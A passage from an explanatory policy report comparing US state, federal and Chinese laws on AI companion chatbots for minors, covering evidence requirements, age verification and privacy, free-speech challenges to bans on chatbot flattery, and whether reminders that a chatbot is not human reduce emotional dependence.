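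Congress has not agreed on a law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks and make chatbots disclose every 30 minutes that they are not human. The SAFE KIDS Act, introduced in June 2026, cites unhealthy emotional dependence among its reasons (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)).

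The House passed a broader package on children's online safety that month, but the Senate has different versions of some measures (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

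### Does any law require evidence about effects over time?

| Law | Main duties begin | Evidence before release | Evidence after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first law | November 2025 | None | None |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | None | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| China | July 2026 | Safety assessment | New assessment after major changes or when use passes a threshold |
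| New York, second law | January 2027 | None | None, though the public can send in complaints |
| California, Adam's Law | July 2027 | Risk assessment | Independent audits, the first by January 2029 |

In the United States, Adam's Law comes closest to requiring tests for these harms. A company must assess the risk of severe psychological harm to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. But the law sets no minimum length for a test and does not require children to take part. A company could rely on public benchmarks of short conversations if it explained why it had done nothing else.

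The duty to repeat the assessment for each substantial modification also favours quick tests. ChatGPT's models change too often for a six-month study of each one. A company could instead study a lasting feature such as memory and cite the results in each assessment. The law would allow this but doesn't require it.

The audits mainly check whether a company has followed the law's procedures. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, an exemption that probably covers most specialist companion apps. Full reports sent to the attorney general are confidential, but companies must publish a summary.

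The law requires only one study with real people. Every two years, a company must test whether representative samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Contacting the same children six months later to ask about their sleep, friends and reliance on the chatbot would cost little more.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in an analysis that the full effects of replacing human connection with AI are unknown. An earlier draft of SB 1119 would have required the attorney general to establish a process for qualified researchers (California Legislature), but the final law omits this requirement.

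China requires a safety assessment when a service launches, when new technology changes it significantly, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) lists these triggers along with risks to national security or the public interest. The user thresholds are useful because a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people would have affected about ten of 100,000 users. But an assessor would find those ten only by examining what happened to users, and the firm's summary doesn't mention a requirement to do this.

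The American laws could still produce evidence by accident, because they start at different times. Researchers could survey teenagers in New York, California and states without such rules, then compare how their loneliness and chatbot use change. The first survey would have to happen before New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Age checks and privacy

A company that treats children differently has to know which users are children, so it has to check adults too. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) objects that adults may have to prove their age to use ordinary features. This is a serious privacy risk because people discuss their marriages and illnesses with chatbots, and a leaked identity document could connect those conversations to a name.

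The laws try to limit the loss of privacy from age checks. New York requires companies to offer more than one method of checking age, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Companies must generally delete the information immediately. In California, a phone's operating system can pass on an age bracket without a birth date. For people who use a web browser, draft rules would allow facial age estimates, identity documents or cryptographic proof of age.

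California also lets a company skip age checks if it gives everyone the protections meant for children. Few companies are likely to do this, because adults would then face the two-hour limit until the company knew their age.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans have been ineffective for social media and would also fail for chatbots. Ambrose prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls depend on a parent knowing about the problem, and several of the families who sued say they did not know.

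### Isolated users who lose support

A law that bans emotional conversation with chatbots could remove a source of comfort without replacing it for lonely teenagers who may have nobody else to talk to late at night. It may also push some users towards small platforms with weaker safeguards. New York's ban on unprompted questions about feelings is the clearest example, because a chatbot that detects a change in a child's mood could not ask about it until the child mentioned it.

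Supporters can reply that the comfort appears to be brief. Trials lasting weeks have mostly found no lasting relief from loneliness, and both states allow a chatbot to refer a child to human help. Those findings are a good argument against treating companions as a remedy for loneliness, but the participants were mostly adults and university students. The trials therefore provide little evidence about a 14-year-old in crisis who suddenly loses a chatbot he relies on. A gradual withdrawal with access to a counsellor would be safer than an overnight ban, whatever the long-term effects.

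### Free speech and vague rules

A ban on flattery or personal opinions restricts what a chatbot may write, so companies can challenge it under the First Amendment. A December 2025 executive order created a federal task force to contest state AI laws on free-speech and other constitutional grounds (Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*), so the task force may also challenge such a ban.

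States have more freedom to protect children than adults, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. But that case concerned sexual material, which states may already keep from minors, not speech such as an assistant's praise for a child's poem. As in the lawsuits, rules about features such as session length and memory are probably easier to defend than rules about what an assistant says.

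New York's ban on flattery is also vague. It does not define the term and applies at any point in a conversation, so one overenthusiastic sentence might count. California prohibits only praise that is disproportionate to the context and asks for reasonable measures to prevent it. This standard is more realistic because nobody can fully predict the software's replies.

### Do reminders work?

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argues that reminding users that a chatbot is software helps even if they already know, because the reminder interrupts the process by which they develop feelings for the chatbot (Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*). But participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew that they were talking to an AI, and many still grew sadder about losing it.

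The timing of the reminders is a bigger weakness, since OpenAI's figures suggest that few teenagers use ChatGPT for three hours at a time. Someone who talks to a companion for 50 minutes every night would never see a three-hour reminder, even after a year. In New York, they would see the notice at the start of each night's conversation, but they might soon stop reading it.

Companies could test reminders much more easily than they could test for psychosis. Separation distress is measured with a questionnaire, so a trial that gave reminders to half of a few thousand volunteers could detect even a small effect. A company could run that trial in a month, then try reminders after 20 minutes, an hour and three hours to see whether timing matters.
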